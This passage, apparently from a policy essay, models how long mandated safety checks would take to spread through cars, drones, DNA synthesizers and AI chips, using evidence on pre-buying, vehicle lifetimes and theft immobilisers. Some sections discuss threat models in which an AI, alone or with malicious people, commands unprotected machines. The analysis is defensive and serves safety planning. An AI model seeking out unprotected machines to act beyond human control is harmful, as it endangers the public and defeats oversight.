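Cameras were an easy case because the technology existed and buyers liked it. NHTSA estimated that 73 percent of new vehicles would have had cameras by 2018 even without the mandate. If nobody had fitted them voluntarily, coverage would have reached 95 percent about 41 years after the law, according to the formula. A component that checks safety proofs would start without this voluntary adoption, and officials would first have to write a standard for something nobody has built at scale.

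Regulators can also delay a published date. In *EPA punts tailpipe emissions standards*, Guillén (2026) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in May 2026 to delay pollution limits already scheduled for new cars and light trucks. If nobody complies early, each year of delay moves every later coverage date back by a year.

### Buying ahead of the rule

A long notice period gives manufacturers time to redesign their products, but it also lets buyers stock up on the old ones. American trucking companies stocked up on trucks before the EPA tightened its limits on heavy diesel engines in 2007, six years after announcing the change. The agency expected the new limits to add $3,230 to the price of a truck, while industry analysts and manufacturers predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000.

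Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018), in *Anticipation and environmental regulation*, estimated that companies bought 31,164 extra trucks before the limits took effect, and that sales then fell by a similar amount. To separate this from ordinary swings in demand, they predicted monthly sales from oil prices, economic output and the time of year, then compared actual sales with the predictions. They put the environmental damage from the extra trucks at up to $118 million.

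American companies were buying well over 200,000 such trucks a year, so the extra purchases equaled less than two months' sales. NADA, the American dealers' association, cites a much higher figure from an industry survey: 104,077 trucks, or around five months' sales. Its members sell trucks and had an interest in showing that the rules disrupted the market. For an earlier engine standard, Lam and Bausell (2007) found that truck production rose by 20 to 23 percent in the six months before the compliance date, an increase equal to five or six weeks of normal output.

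The consultancy ERM (2022) studied four engine standards that took effect between 2004 and 2014. It found no sign that buying trucks ahead of the standards affected employment at truck factories. This doesn't rule out a shift in sales, because factories may be able to handle a short surge in orders without hiring.

In the example of 1,000 synthesizers that each last 20 years, laboratories buy 50 a year. If they bring forward half a year's purchases, they install 25 extra machines without the check just before the mandate date and buy 25 fewer with it afterwards. Coverage after one year is 2.5 percent instead of 5, and it stays about half a year behind. By the same reasoning, the truck buyers delayed the spread of cleaner engines by between six weeks and five months.

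Buying ahead also causes some old machines to be scrapped. In theory, according to an earlier working paper by Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), the extra trucks lower freight rates, so the oldest trucks are no longer worth running. That reduced pollution because the oldest engines were the dirtiest. It would not increase the coverage of a safety check, since neither the scrapped machine nor its replacement would have one.

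Regulators can reduce the rush by avoiding a sudden jump in price. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest phasing in a standard or giving manufacturers credit for complying early. These measures may work less well for a check that blocks commands, because a laboratory that fears a new synthesizer will block legitimate orders has a reason to buy the old model even at the same price.

### The Gruenspecht effect

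A rule that makes new equipment more expensive can keep old equipment in use longer. Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect, after Howard Gruenspecht, who described it in 1982 for car emission standards.

Suppose an old car needs a $2,200 repair and would sell for $2,000 once repaired. Its owner would normally scrap it. If a new rule raises the price of new cars, some buyers turn to used cars instead, and used prices rise. If the repaired car would now sell for $2,400, the repair is worth paying for and the car stays on the road.

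Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins derive the same effect for trucks. Companies buy trucks until the expected profit over a truck's life just covers its purchase price, M. They retire a truck when its yearly running costs exceed the yearly revenue it can earn, P. If M rises, companies buy fewer trucks until freight becomes scarce enough to raise P. With a discount rate r and a truck life of T years, the required rise is

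dP/dM = r / (1 − e^(−rT))

With a 5 percent discount rate and a 20-year life, a $10,000 price increase raises the revenue each new truck must earn by about $790 a year. If the running costs of a 20-year-old truck grow by $400 a year, owners can keep it about two years longer before replacing it.

The $400 is an invented figure, and measurements for cars suggest a weaker response. The response is usually measured by the scrappage elasticity, the percentage change in the scrapping rate when used vehicle values rise by 1 percent. In *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015) estimated it at −0.7 by studying how petrol prices changed the value and scrapping of cars with different fuel economy. A 10 percent rise in used values would therefore cut scrapping by about 7 percent. In their model of fuel-economy standards, 13 to 16 percent of the expected fuel savings disappear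 because people keep older cars for longer.

Three years later, Bento, Roth and Zuo, in *Vehicle Lifetime and Scrappage Behavior*, estimated an even weaker response of −0.36, using American vehicle counts from 1969 to 2014. Their results ranged from −0.01 to −0.51 depending on the method. Some earlier simulations had used −3, which came from a temporary offer to buy old cars. Bento and colleagues argue that such offers exaggerate the response to a lasting price change, because owners can scrap cars early that they already planned to scrap. American regulators, by contrast, had assumed that prices had no effect on scrapping.

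If the mean life of American vehicles rose from 20 years to 22 and the shape parameter stayed at 2, reaching any given level of coverage would take a tenth longer. Reaching 95 percent would take 34.4 years instead of the 31.3 in the earlier table for American cars.

The 34.4-year figure is calculated as if vehicles had always lasted 22 years. If owners start keeping vehicles longer only on the mandate date, 95 percent coverage takes just under 35 years, because the fleet on that date is younger than it would be if they had always kept vehicles that long.

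Those two extra years would require a large price increase. With a shape parameter of 2, the risk of scrapping would have to fall by 17 percent at every age. For that to happen, used values would have to rise by about 31 percent if the elasticity is −0.7, or about 70 percent if it is −0.36. NHTSA put the cost of a complete rear camera system at no more than $142. On a $30,000 car, with used values rising in proportion, that would add only about 12 days to the mean life, even with an elasticity of −0.7.

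A cheap component should therefore have little effect on service life through its price alone. The bigger risk is that owners dislike what the check does. If the check blocks flights that an old drone would make, buyers may pay extra for the old one, which has the same effect as a price increase on new drones. Nobody has measured this effect for any of the equipment that Tegmark and Omohundro want to protect.

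Vehicles have also been lasting longer for reasons unrelated to any single rule. Bento and colleagues found that the average life of American passenger cars rose from 12.2 years in the 1970s to 15.6 in the 2000s. Both figures are less certain than they look, because the counts stopped at age 14 and survival beyond that was extrapolated. The 20-year estimate used here also includes light trucks, which owners scrap at lower rates than cars of the same age.

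### New trucks with old engines

Owners can also avoid a rule by rebuilding. A glider kit is a new truck cab and frame, with a front axle and brakes but no engine. An assembler adds an engine, transmission and rear axle, often from a scrapped truck. The result looks like a new truck but, according to the assemblers, costs about 25 percent less.

The Congressional Research Service's *Glider Kit, Engine, and Vehicle Regulations* (2018) describes how the small trade in glider trucks grew after the 2007 engine standard. Assemblers built a few hundred of these trucks a year between 2004 and 2006, mostly to reuse good engines from crashed vehicles. For 2015 and later, the EPA assumed sales of 10,000 a year. Most of the engines reportedly dated from around 1998 to 2001. In EPA highway-speed tests, selected glider trucks emitted about 43 times as much nitrogen oxide and 55 times as much particulate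 matter as recent conventional trucks.

The EPA estimated that, without new limits, glider trucks could make up 5 percent of heavy tractor units on the road by 2025 and produce about a third of all heavy-tractor emissions of both pollutants. In October 2016 it decided to treat a used engine in a new truck body as a new engine. The engine had to meet the standards for the year the truck was assembled, unless it was still fairly new or had travelled less than 100,000 miles. From 2018, small assemblers could still build as many trucks a year outside these rules as they had built in their best year between 2010 and 2014, up to a maximum of 300.

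In November 2017 the EPA, under a new administration, proposed to repeal the limits. In July 2018 it announced that it would not enforce the 300-truck cap, but it reversed this decision later that month after a court challenge (Lockridge, 2018, *GHG Phase 2 Glider Kit Restrictions to be Enforced After All*). EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) repealed all greenhouse gas standards for heavy vehicles, one of two sets of standards that the 2016 rule applied to gliders. The repeal leaves the standards for conventional pollutants in place, according to Mondaq's *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*.

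Rebuilding makes coverage hard to estimate from sales, because a count by registration year would list a glider truck, which has an old engine in a new body, as new. It can also limit the coverage a mandate ever reaches, as exempt spare parts can for factory controllers. A hardware mandate can prevent this by defining "new" by the part that contains the check. An old flight controller in a new drone frame would then have to meet the current standard, as would an old control board in a refurbished synthesizer.

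### Four ways to reach machines sooner

A regulator that doesn't want to wait for turnover can have the check added to old machines, activate a component they already contain, put the check in a part that owners replace often, or pay owners to scrap old machines early. Each method works only on certain machines. The table shows each method applied to equipment with a mean life of 20 years and a shape parameter of 2, which would otherwise take 31.3 years to reach 95 percent coverage.

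| Method | What must already be true of the old machine | Example | Years to 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofit | It has room for a device between the command and the moving parts, and a technician can fit and test it | Half of all old machines, regardless of age | 26.2 |
| Retrofit | As above | All machines under ten years old | 21.3 |
| Switching on dormant hardware | It contains a suitable secured component and accepts trusted updates | Every machine sold in the previous six years | 25.3 |
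| Check in a replaceable part | It can't run without the part, and owners can't get old versions | Part with a mean life of eight years | 12.5 |
| Early retirement | Someone can find it and make sure it is destroyed | 0.27 percent of machines | 31.3 |

**Retrofit.** The first two rows cover almost the same number of machines, since about 47 percent of the installed base is under ten years old. Retrofitting the younger machines saves twice as much time as retrofitting the older ones, because the younger ones would otherwise stay in use longer. They are also likely to be easier to modify. A regulator with limited money should therefore start with the newest unprotected machines.

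Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins note that modifying old equipment often costs more than building a feature into new equipment. ADS-B Out and Remote ID were also much simpler retrofits than a device that blocks commands would be.

**Dormant hardware.** A government could speed up a rollout by requiring a secured component in new machines while officials are still writing the detailed standard. If writing the standard took six years, as it did for rear cameras, 29 percent of machines would have the component by the time it was ready. An update could then switch the component on in those machines.

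Choosing a component early is difficult because no one yet knows exactly what it must do. If the final standard needs more computing power than the component has, owners will have paid for a useless part. Updates also have to reach the machines. Many PCs had a TPM years before Windows 11 required one, but some owners still had to switch it on in the firmware.

If the check is built into a replaceable part, the formula still applies, but with the mean life of the part instead of the machine. Suppose a factory machine lasts 20 years on average and its control module lasts eight. If every replacement module has the check, 95 percent of machines have it after 12.5 years. A check built into the reagent cartridges for DNA synthesizers could spread even faster, since laboratories use up cartridges within months.

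This method fails if owners can keep buying the old part, which the EU's exemption for identical spare parts would allow. Dealers could also stockpile old modules before the mandate date. The part must also have enough control over the machine to stop a command, which rules out most filters, batteries and motors.

**Early retirement.** This method doesn't involve changing the old machine, so it works even for equipment that nobody could modify. But it requires destroying the machine, because one sold abroad would still run without the check.

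### The 2009 scrappage scheme

The United States tried large-scale early retirement of vehicles in the summer of 2009. Under the Car Allowance Rebate System, known as "Cash for Clunkers", buyers got $3,500 or $4,500 towards a more efficient new vehicle if they traded in an old one that used a lot of fuel. Dealers had to destroy the old engine. In about two months the scheme removed nearly 680,000 vehicles and cost just under $3 billion, or about $4,200 per vehicle.

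The scheme removed about 0.27 percent of the country's roughly 250 million cars and light trucks. Ordinary scrapping, at 4.5 percent a year, removes that many in about three weeks.

Some of those vehicles would soon have been scrapped anyway, but nobody can observe what their owners would otherwise have done. The formula gives a rough estimate that 29 percent would have been scrapped within five years and half within nine, if the typical trade-in was 15 years old and as durable as the average vehicle of that age. The true shares were probably higher, because owners had the most reason to trade in vehicles worth less than the rebate. Bento and colleagues cite one study that found this selection strongly affected the early results of a San Francisco scheme, and another that judged the national scheme an expensive way to improve fuel economy.

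If a government ran a scheme of the same relative size on the mandate date of a safety rule, and every replacement had the check, coverage would immediately rise by 0.27 percentage points. Turnover would have achieved the same rise in about three weeks. Coverage would reach 95 percent only about three days earlier, because 2 percent of those 15-year-old vehicles would have lasted another 31 years.

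A scrappage scheme would have to be far larger to speed up the rollout substantially. To reach 95 percent coverage after 21 years instead of 31, a government would have to remove 13 percent of the fleet at that point. In a fleet of 289 million, that is 38 million vehicles, which would cost about $160 billion at the 2009 average payment. Owners who expected the offer might also keep old vehicles until it opened, so the government would have to buy even more.

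Early retirement is much more practical for small numbers of expensive machines. Buying 1,000 DNA synthesizers at the SYNTAX's 2024 price of $292,000 would cost $292 million, about a tenth as much as the 2009 scheme, and used machines should be cheaper. Finding them all would be harder, since no register lists them.

### Which changes affect the minimum

Long rulemaking and buying ahead delay the start of the rollout, but turnover then takes about as long as it otherwise would. Higher prices for new equipment lengthen the rollout, though probably only slightly if the component is cheap. Rebuilding can keep coverage from ever reaching the target. All of these add to the minimum time that the coverage formula gives.

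Retrofits, dormant hardware and early retirement can all make a rollout faster than that minimum, because they protect or remove a machine before its owner would have replaced it. Putting the check in a replaceable part also avoids waiting for the machine to wear out, but the rollout still has to wait until the part is replaced. A machine's design largely determines which of these methods will work on it later, so manufacturers who leave room for a secured component now could save regulators years of waiting.

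## What partial coverage protects against

A given level of partial coverage can prevent most accidents but hardly any deliberate attacks. A car with automatic braking is less likely to hit someone even if no other car has it, but a DNA synthesizer that blocks dangerous sequences doesn't stop a group that can use a different synthesizer.

### Accidents

Suppose N machines would each cause h accidents a year without the check, and the check prevents a share e of them. With coverage C, the expected number of accidents is

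N × h × (1 − e × C)

If 1,000 factory controllers would each cause 0.01 accidents a year without the check, and the check prevents 60 percent of those accidents, the factories have 10 accidents a year with no coverage, 7 at 50 percent coverage, 4.3 at 95 percent and 4 at full coverage. Each newly protected machine prevents the same number of accidents, so the long wait for the last 5 percent of machines adds only 0.3 accidents a year.

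The National Safety Council cites a projection that driver assistance features could prevent about 249,000 deaths in the United States between 2021 and 2050, with 152,000 in the most pessimistic scenario and 298,000 in the most optimistic. Much of that benefit would come before every car had them.

### Coverage by distance driven

People drive new cars more than old ones, so a safety feature covers a larger share of miles driven than of cars. NHTS's *Average Annual Vehicle Miles of Travel Per Vehicle (Best Estimate)*, a table from the US government's 2009 travel survey, gives an average of 14,368 miles a year for one-year-old vehicles, 11,140 at age ten, 7,716 at ages 20 to 24 and 6,251 at 25 or more.

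The next table combines the survey's figures for each age with the earlier formula for American cars, which assumes a 20-year mean life, a Weibull shape of 2 and constant sales.

| Years after the mandate date | Coverage by number of cars | Coverage by distance driven |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 32% |
| 10 | 47% | 57% |
| 15 | 65% | 75% |
| 20 | 79% | 86% |
| 31 | 95% | 97% |

Measured by distance driven, coverage reaches 50 percent after 8.5 years instead of 10.8, and 95 percent after 28 years instead of 31. The survey is old, and the Vehicle Technologies Office's *Diesel Vehicles Traveled More Miles than Other Household Vehicle Types in 2022* (2024) gives a higher average of 14,200 miles for all household vehicles. But a higher average doesn't by itself change the results, because the calculation depends only on how mileage at one age compares with mileage at another.

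Newer evidence suggests that this pattern has lasted. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey* (2024) found that drivers made 27 percent of their trips in vehicles under five years old, 33 percent in vehicles aged five to nine and 40 percent in older ones. Vehicles under ten years old made 60 percent of trips, close to their 57 percent share of distance in the table. The survey assigned all of a person's trips to the vehicle they drove most, so it may miss some trips in older second cars.

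Distance driven is still an imperfect guide to harm. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety also cites a government estimate that 66 percent of the people who died inside passenger vehicles in 2022 were in vehicles more than ten years old. If deaths keep the same pattern, a feature that had been on every new car for ten years would be present in only about a third of the vehicles in which people die. Older cars protect their occupants less well and have different drivers. More than a third of drivers aged 16 to 19, for example, used a vehicle over 14 years old. The benefit of a feature that prevents crashes could therefore grow more slowly than its share of distance driven, or even its share of cars.

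How far a vehicle is driven matters much less for deliberate misuse. A 30-year-old pickup truck that its owner drives twice a month adds almost nothing to total mileage, but someone can still buy or steal it for a single attack.

### The weakest link

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described three ways in which individual contributions can combine into a public good, meaning something that benefits a whole community. If person i contributes xᵢ, the community gets an amount X:

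- Under summation, X is the total of all the contributions.
- Under the weakest-link rule, X is the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain.
- Under the best-shot rule, X is the largest contribution, as when the community needs only one person to succeed.

Protection from accidents follows Hirshleifer's summation rule fairly closely. Protection from an attacker who needs only one machine, and can choose any, is closer to his weakest-link rule. If 999 of 1,000 synthesizers refuse a dangerous sequence, the attacker uses the last one, so everyone's safety depends on that machine's owner.

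The weakest-link analogy assumes that the attacker can find the weak machine. If attackers can't tell which machines have the check and try them at random, then at coverage C they must try an average of 1/(1 − C) machines to find an unprotected one. That is 2 machines at 50 percent coverage, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. The first half of the rollout adds one machine to the search, while going from 95 to 99 percent adds 80. Most of the protection therefore comes late, but it doesn't all depend on the last machine. Cornes (2007) calls cases between summation and the strict weakest-link rule "weaker link", and this search seems to be one of them.

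Attackers can often find an unprotected machine without searching at random, because a model number or a sales advert may show that it is older than the rule. But a protected machine could report the commands it refuses, so at 50 percent coverage, an attacker choosing at random would have an even chance of triggering a report on the first attempt.

The analogy also needs changing for an attack with several stages, such as the pandemic example. Each stage is only as secure as its weakest machine, but overall protection depends on the most secure stage, because blocking any stage stops the attack. If coverage is 95 percent for chips, synthesizers and drones, and the attackers get one of each at random, the chance that all three are unprotected is 1 in 8,000. These odds offer no protection if the attackers can choose their machines.

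Hirshleifer argued that under the weakest-link rule, people are less likely to contribute too little, because anyone who does so reduces everyone's protection, including their own. That reasoning doesn't carry over well to old machines. An owner planning an attack wants the machine to stay unprotected, and an honest owner who knows that thousands of other old machines are still running gains little by upgrading one. A regulator therefore can't count on owners to complete the rollout voluntarily.

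### What car thieves did

Car theft is a good test of partial coverage because thieves can choose which car to steal. An electronic immobiliser stops a car's engine from starting without the right key. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998, but not in cars already on the road.

*Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a study for the British government, estimated that 5 percent of British vehicles had immobilisers in 1993, 52 percent in 2000 and 95 percent in 2009. Thefts in England and Wales began to fall after 1993, too early for immobilisers to have been the main cause. The study therefore compared recorded thefts in each country before and after half of its vehicles had immobilisers.

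| Country | Half of vehicles fitted | Change in thefts over the previous five years | Change over the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 2000 | −33% | −41% |
| Scotland | 2000 | −31% | −35% |
| Netherlands | 2000 | −5% | −44% |
| Sweden | 2000 | +9% | −39% |
| Australia | 2000 | +9% | −46% |
| United States | 2006 | −2% | −34% |
| Canada | 2006 | −6% | −46% |

Thefts fell by at least a third everywhere in the second period, regardless of the trend in the first. The table doesn't prove that 50 percent is a threshold, because other influences on crime were changing too and the dates are estimates. For England and Wales, Morgan and colleagues tentatively credit immobilisers with between a quarter and a half of the total fall in vehicle thefts.

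One reason for the delay is that thieves already preferred older cars. In 1992, British cars registered in 1985 had the highest theft rate, so the first immobilisers went into cars that thieves were less likely to steal anyway. Thieves also changed targets. About 2 percent of British cars registered in 1990 were stolen in 1997, and more than 3 percent were stolen in 2003, even though the overall theft rate had fallen.

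van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, measured this shift in the Netherlands by comparing 24 car models that got the device as standard in different years. Their estimates imply that theft rates fell by about 37 percent for cars with immobilisers and rose by about 30 percent for older cars without them. (The paper gives 46 and 26 percent because it reads logarithmic coefficients directly as percentages.) The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the net reduction in thefts at 40 percent.

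If both effects had been the same size throughout the rollout, and old and new cars had started with equal theft rates, total thefts would not have fallen until about 45 percent of cars had the device. This figure is rough because the estimate for the older cars is imprecise, and their theft rate probably rose less at first, when thieves still had plenty of unprotected cars to choose from. In that case, total thefts would have started to fall earlier.

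Hidden devices can work at much lower coverage. LoJack is a concealed transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Morgan and colleagues cite research by Ayres and Levitt, who found that it reduced thefts in American cities even though typically fewer than 2 percent of vehicles had it five years after its introduction. If 2 percent of cars have the transmitter, a thief who steals 100 at random has an 87 percent chance of taking at least one that has it. But when LoJack was publicised in Mexico as a feature of one model, thefts of that model rose in neighbouring states where it didn't have the device. Unprotected machines in another country could attract attackers in the same way.

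Security measures seem to reduce theft faster when they cover many targets at once. West Germany required steering locks on all cars in the 1960s, and thefts fell immediately. Britain and the United States required them only on new cars, and any effect there was weaker and slower. Apple's activation lock, which makes a stolen iPhone hard to use, reached almost 80 percent of iPhones within three months through a software update. Thefts from people in England and Wales fell by 24 percent over the following year, after rising by 7 percent the year before.

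These results probably make partial coverage look more effective than it would be against a determined attacker. Many car thieves were opportunists who gave up when stealing became harder, but the more committed ones found other methods, such as burgling houses for car keys. In 2014, fewer than 2 percent of vehicles on the road dated from the 1980s, but those cars were still more likely than newer ones to be stolen in London. A group planning a single attack can spend months looking for one old machine.

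### One machine or a million

At 95 percent coverage, about 14 million American cars would still be unprotected, so an attacker who needs only one could easily find it. Even at 99.9 percent, 289,000 would remain.

An attack that needs a million cars at once, for example to block roads across the country, is harder than one that needs only a few. The attacker can't buy or steal that many, so they would need a single flaw that gives them remote control of all of them. Such flaws can be widespread. In 2015, two security researchers took control of a moving Jeep through its internet-connected entertainment system, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

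The next table shows when fewer than a million unprotected cars would remain within an attacker's reach. It uses the same 20-year mean life and shape parameter of 2, and assumes that the check has no flaws.

| Share of unprotected cars that one attack can reach | Coverage needed | Years after the mandate date |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 47 |
| 10% | 96.5% | 34 |
| 2% | 82.7% | 22 |
| 1% | 65.4% | 15 |

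The shares in the first column are illustrative, but they affect the answer more than any plausible change in vehicle lifetimes. If old cars run many kinds of software, no single flaw can reach most of them, and moderate coverage may be enough to prevent an attack on this scale.

Partial coverage also limits the damage from an attacker who tries to take over as many cars as possible. If one flaw could reach 10 percent of unprotected cars, the attacker would take over 29 million cars at zero coverage and 1.4 million at 95 percent. The harm falls roughly in proportion as coverage rises, as it does for accidents.

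DNA synthesizers are a much harder case, because a single unprotected machine may be enough for misuse. If 1,000 synthesizers last 20 years on average, with a shape parameter of 2, the expected number still unprotected falls to 50 after 31 years, 10 after 41, and one after about 52. Forecasts about the last few machines are very uncertain, but this one strengthens the case for tracking them down individually.

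### Old machines that an AI system can't control

Many old machines may pose less of a threat because an AI system has no way to command them. A remote program can't control a car that has no internet connection and whose pedals are mechanically linked to its brakes. If most unprotected machines are like this, coverage understates how well people are protected from an AI acting alone.

In December 2015, attackers remotely opened circuit breakers in Ukraine and cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The attack did less damage because people could operate the equipment without the network.

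A machine can also lose its connection as it ages. When American phone companies shut down their 3G networks in 2022, some older cars lost emergency calling and remote services.

But owners can connect an old machine long after they buy it. In the Ukrainian attack, the intruders also disabled converters that linked older substation equipment to the network. In 2015, researchers at the University of California, San Diego operated and disabled a Corvette's brakes by sending text messages to a small device plugged into its diagnostic port. Insurers use devices of this kind to record driving. American cars have had a standard diagnostic port since the 1996 model year, but a plug-in device can do far less on a car without electronically controlled brakes or steering.

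People can also operate the machine for the AI. An older synthesizer needs no internet connection if someone types in the sequence, and in the pandemic example the terrorists were already willing to help. Being offline therefore protects more against an AI acting alone than against the combination of malicious people and a capable AI that Tegmark and Omohundro describe.

The argument also weakens over time, because machines sold new today will be among the old ones in 2045. Suppose every car sold since the start of 2015 can receive remote commands, no earlier car can, and a mandate takes effect in January 2030. With a mean life of 20 years and a shape parameter of 2, 65 percent of the unprotected cars would be connected then. That share would rise to 78 percent in 2040 and 93 percent in 2061, because the oldest cars are scrapped first. Once few unprotected cars remained, a remote attacker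 could reach nearly all of them, unless their connections had stopped working.

### Coverage dates and AI forecasts

The next table applies the earlier lifetimes to a mandate that takes effect in January 2030. It assumes constant sales, a shape parameter of 2, and no early fitting, retrofits or forced retirement. Phones and computers instead use the United Nations lifetime curves, and airliners use a shape parameter of 3 and 3 percent yearly growth. The last two columns match forecast dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

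| Equipment | Mean life (years) | 50% coverage | 95% coverage | Coverage in October 2032 | Coverage in January 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer drones | 3–5 | 2032–2033 | 2035–2038 | 51–75% | Over 99% |
| AI chips | 4–6 | 2032–2033 | 2036–2039 | 43–61% | Over 99% |
| Phones and desktop computers | 5.6–8 | 2033–2035 | 2041–2045 | 32–44% | About 99% or more |
| DNA synthesizers | 10–20 | 2035–2041 | 2046–2061 | 14–27% | 79–99% |
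| Industrial robots | 12–15 | 2036–2038 | 2049–2053 | 18–23% | 91–96% |
| Industrial controllers | 15–25 | 2038–2043 | 2053–2069 | 11–18% | 68–91% |
| US cars and light trucks | 20 | 2041 | 2061 | 14% | 79% |
| Airliners | 26–28 | 2040–2041 | 2059–2061 | 14–15% | 78–81% |

The lifetimes for drones, AI chips, synthesizers and controllers are working assumptions, so the dates for this equipment are much less certain than those for cars and airliners.

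Forecasters disagree widely about when AGI will arrive, partly because they define it differently. In July 2026, Metaculus put "weakly general AI" at August 2028 and the "first general AI system" at October 2032. The first milestone requires a single system to pass several tests, including a typed conversation, a school mathematics exam and a video game. The requirements for the second include assembling a model car. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 2050 from its expert panel and 2047 from superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Its definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and both dates assume AGI arrives before 2100.

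If AGI arrived in August 2028, a 2030 mandate would not yet have started. By October 2032, only about one in seven American cars and roughly half of AI chips would have the check. By 2050, coverage would be close to complete for chips and consumer drones, but about a fifth of cars would still lack the check. The institute has said that, judging by recent benchmark results, its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating AI progress, which is a reason not to rely on the later dates.

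In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need, and this measure of speed doesn't depend on a definition of AGI. Over one doubling, a mandate for machines with a 20-year mean life raises coverage by less than 2 percentage points.

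None of these forecasts gives the date when the checks would first be needed. People could misuse a synthesizer with help from an AI that falls well short of AGI, and an AI that excels at office work might still be poor at controlling machines. But to get a check into 95 percent of American cars by October 2032 through normal replacement alone, a government would have had to start its mandate in 2001. For AI chips with a four-year mean life, it would have had to start in mid-2026.
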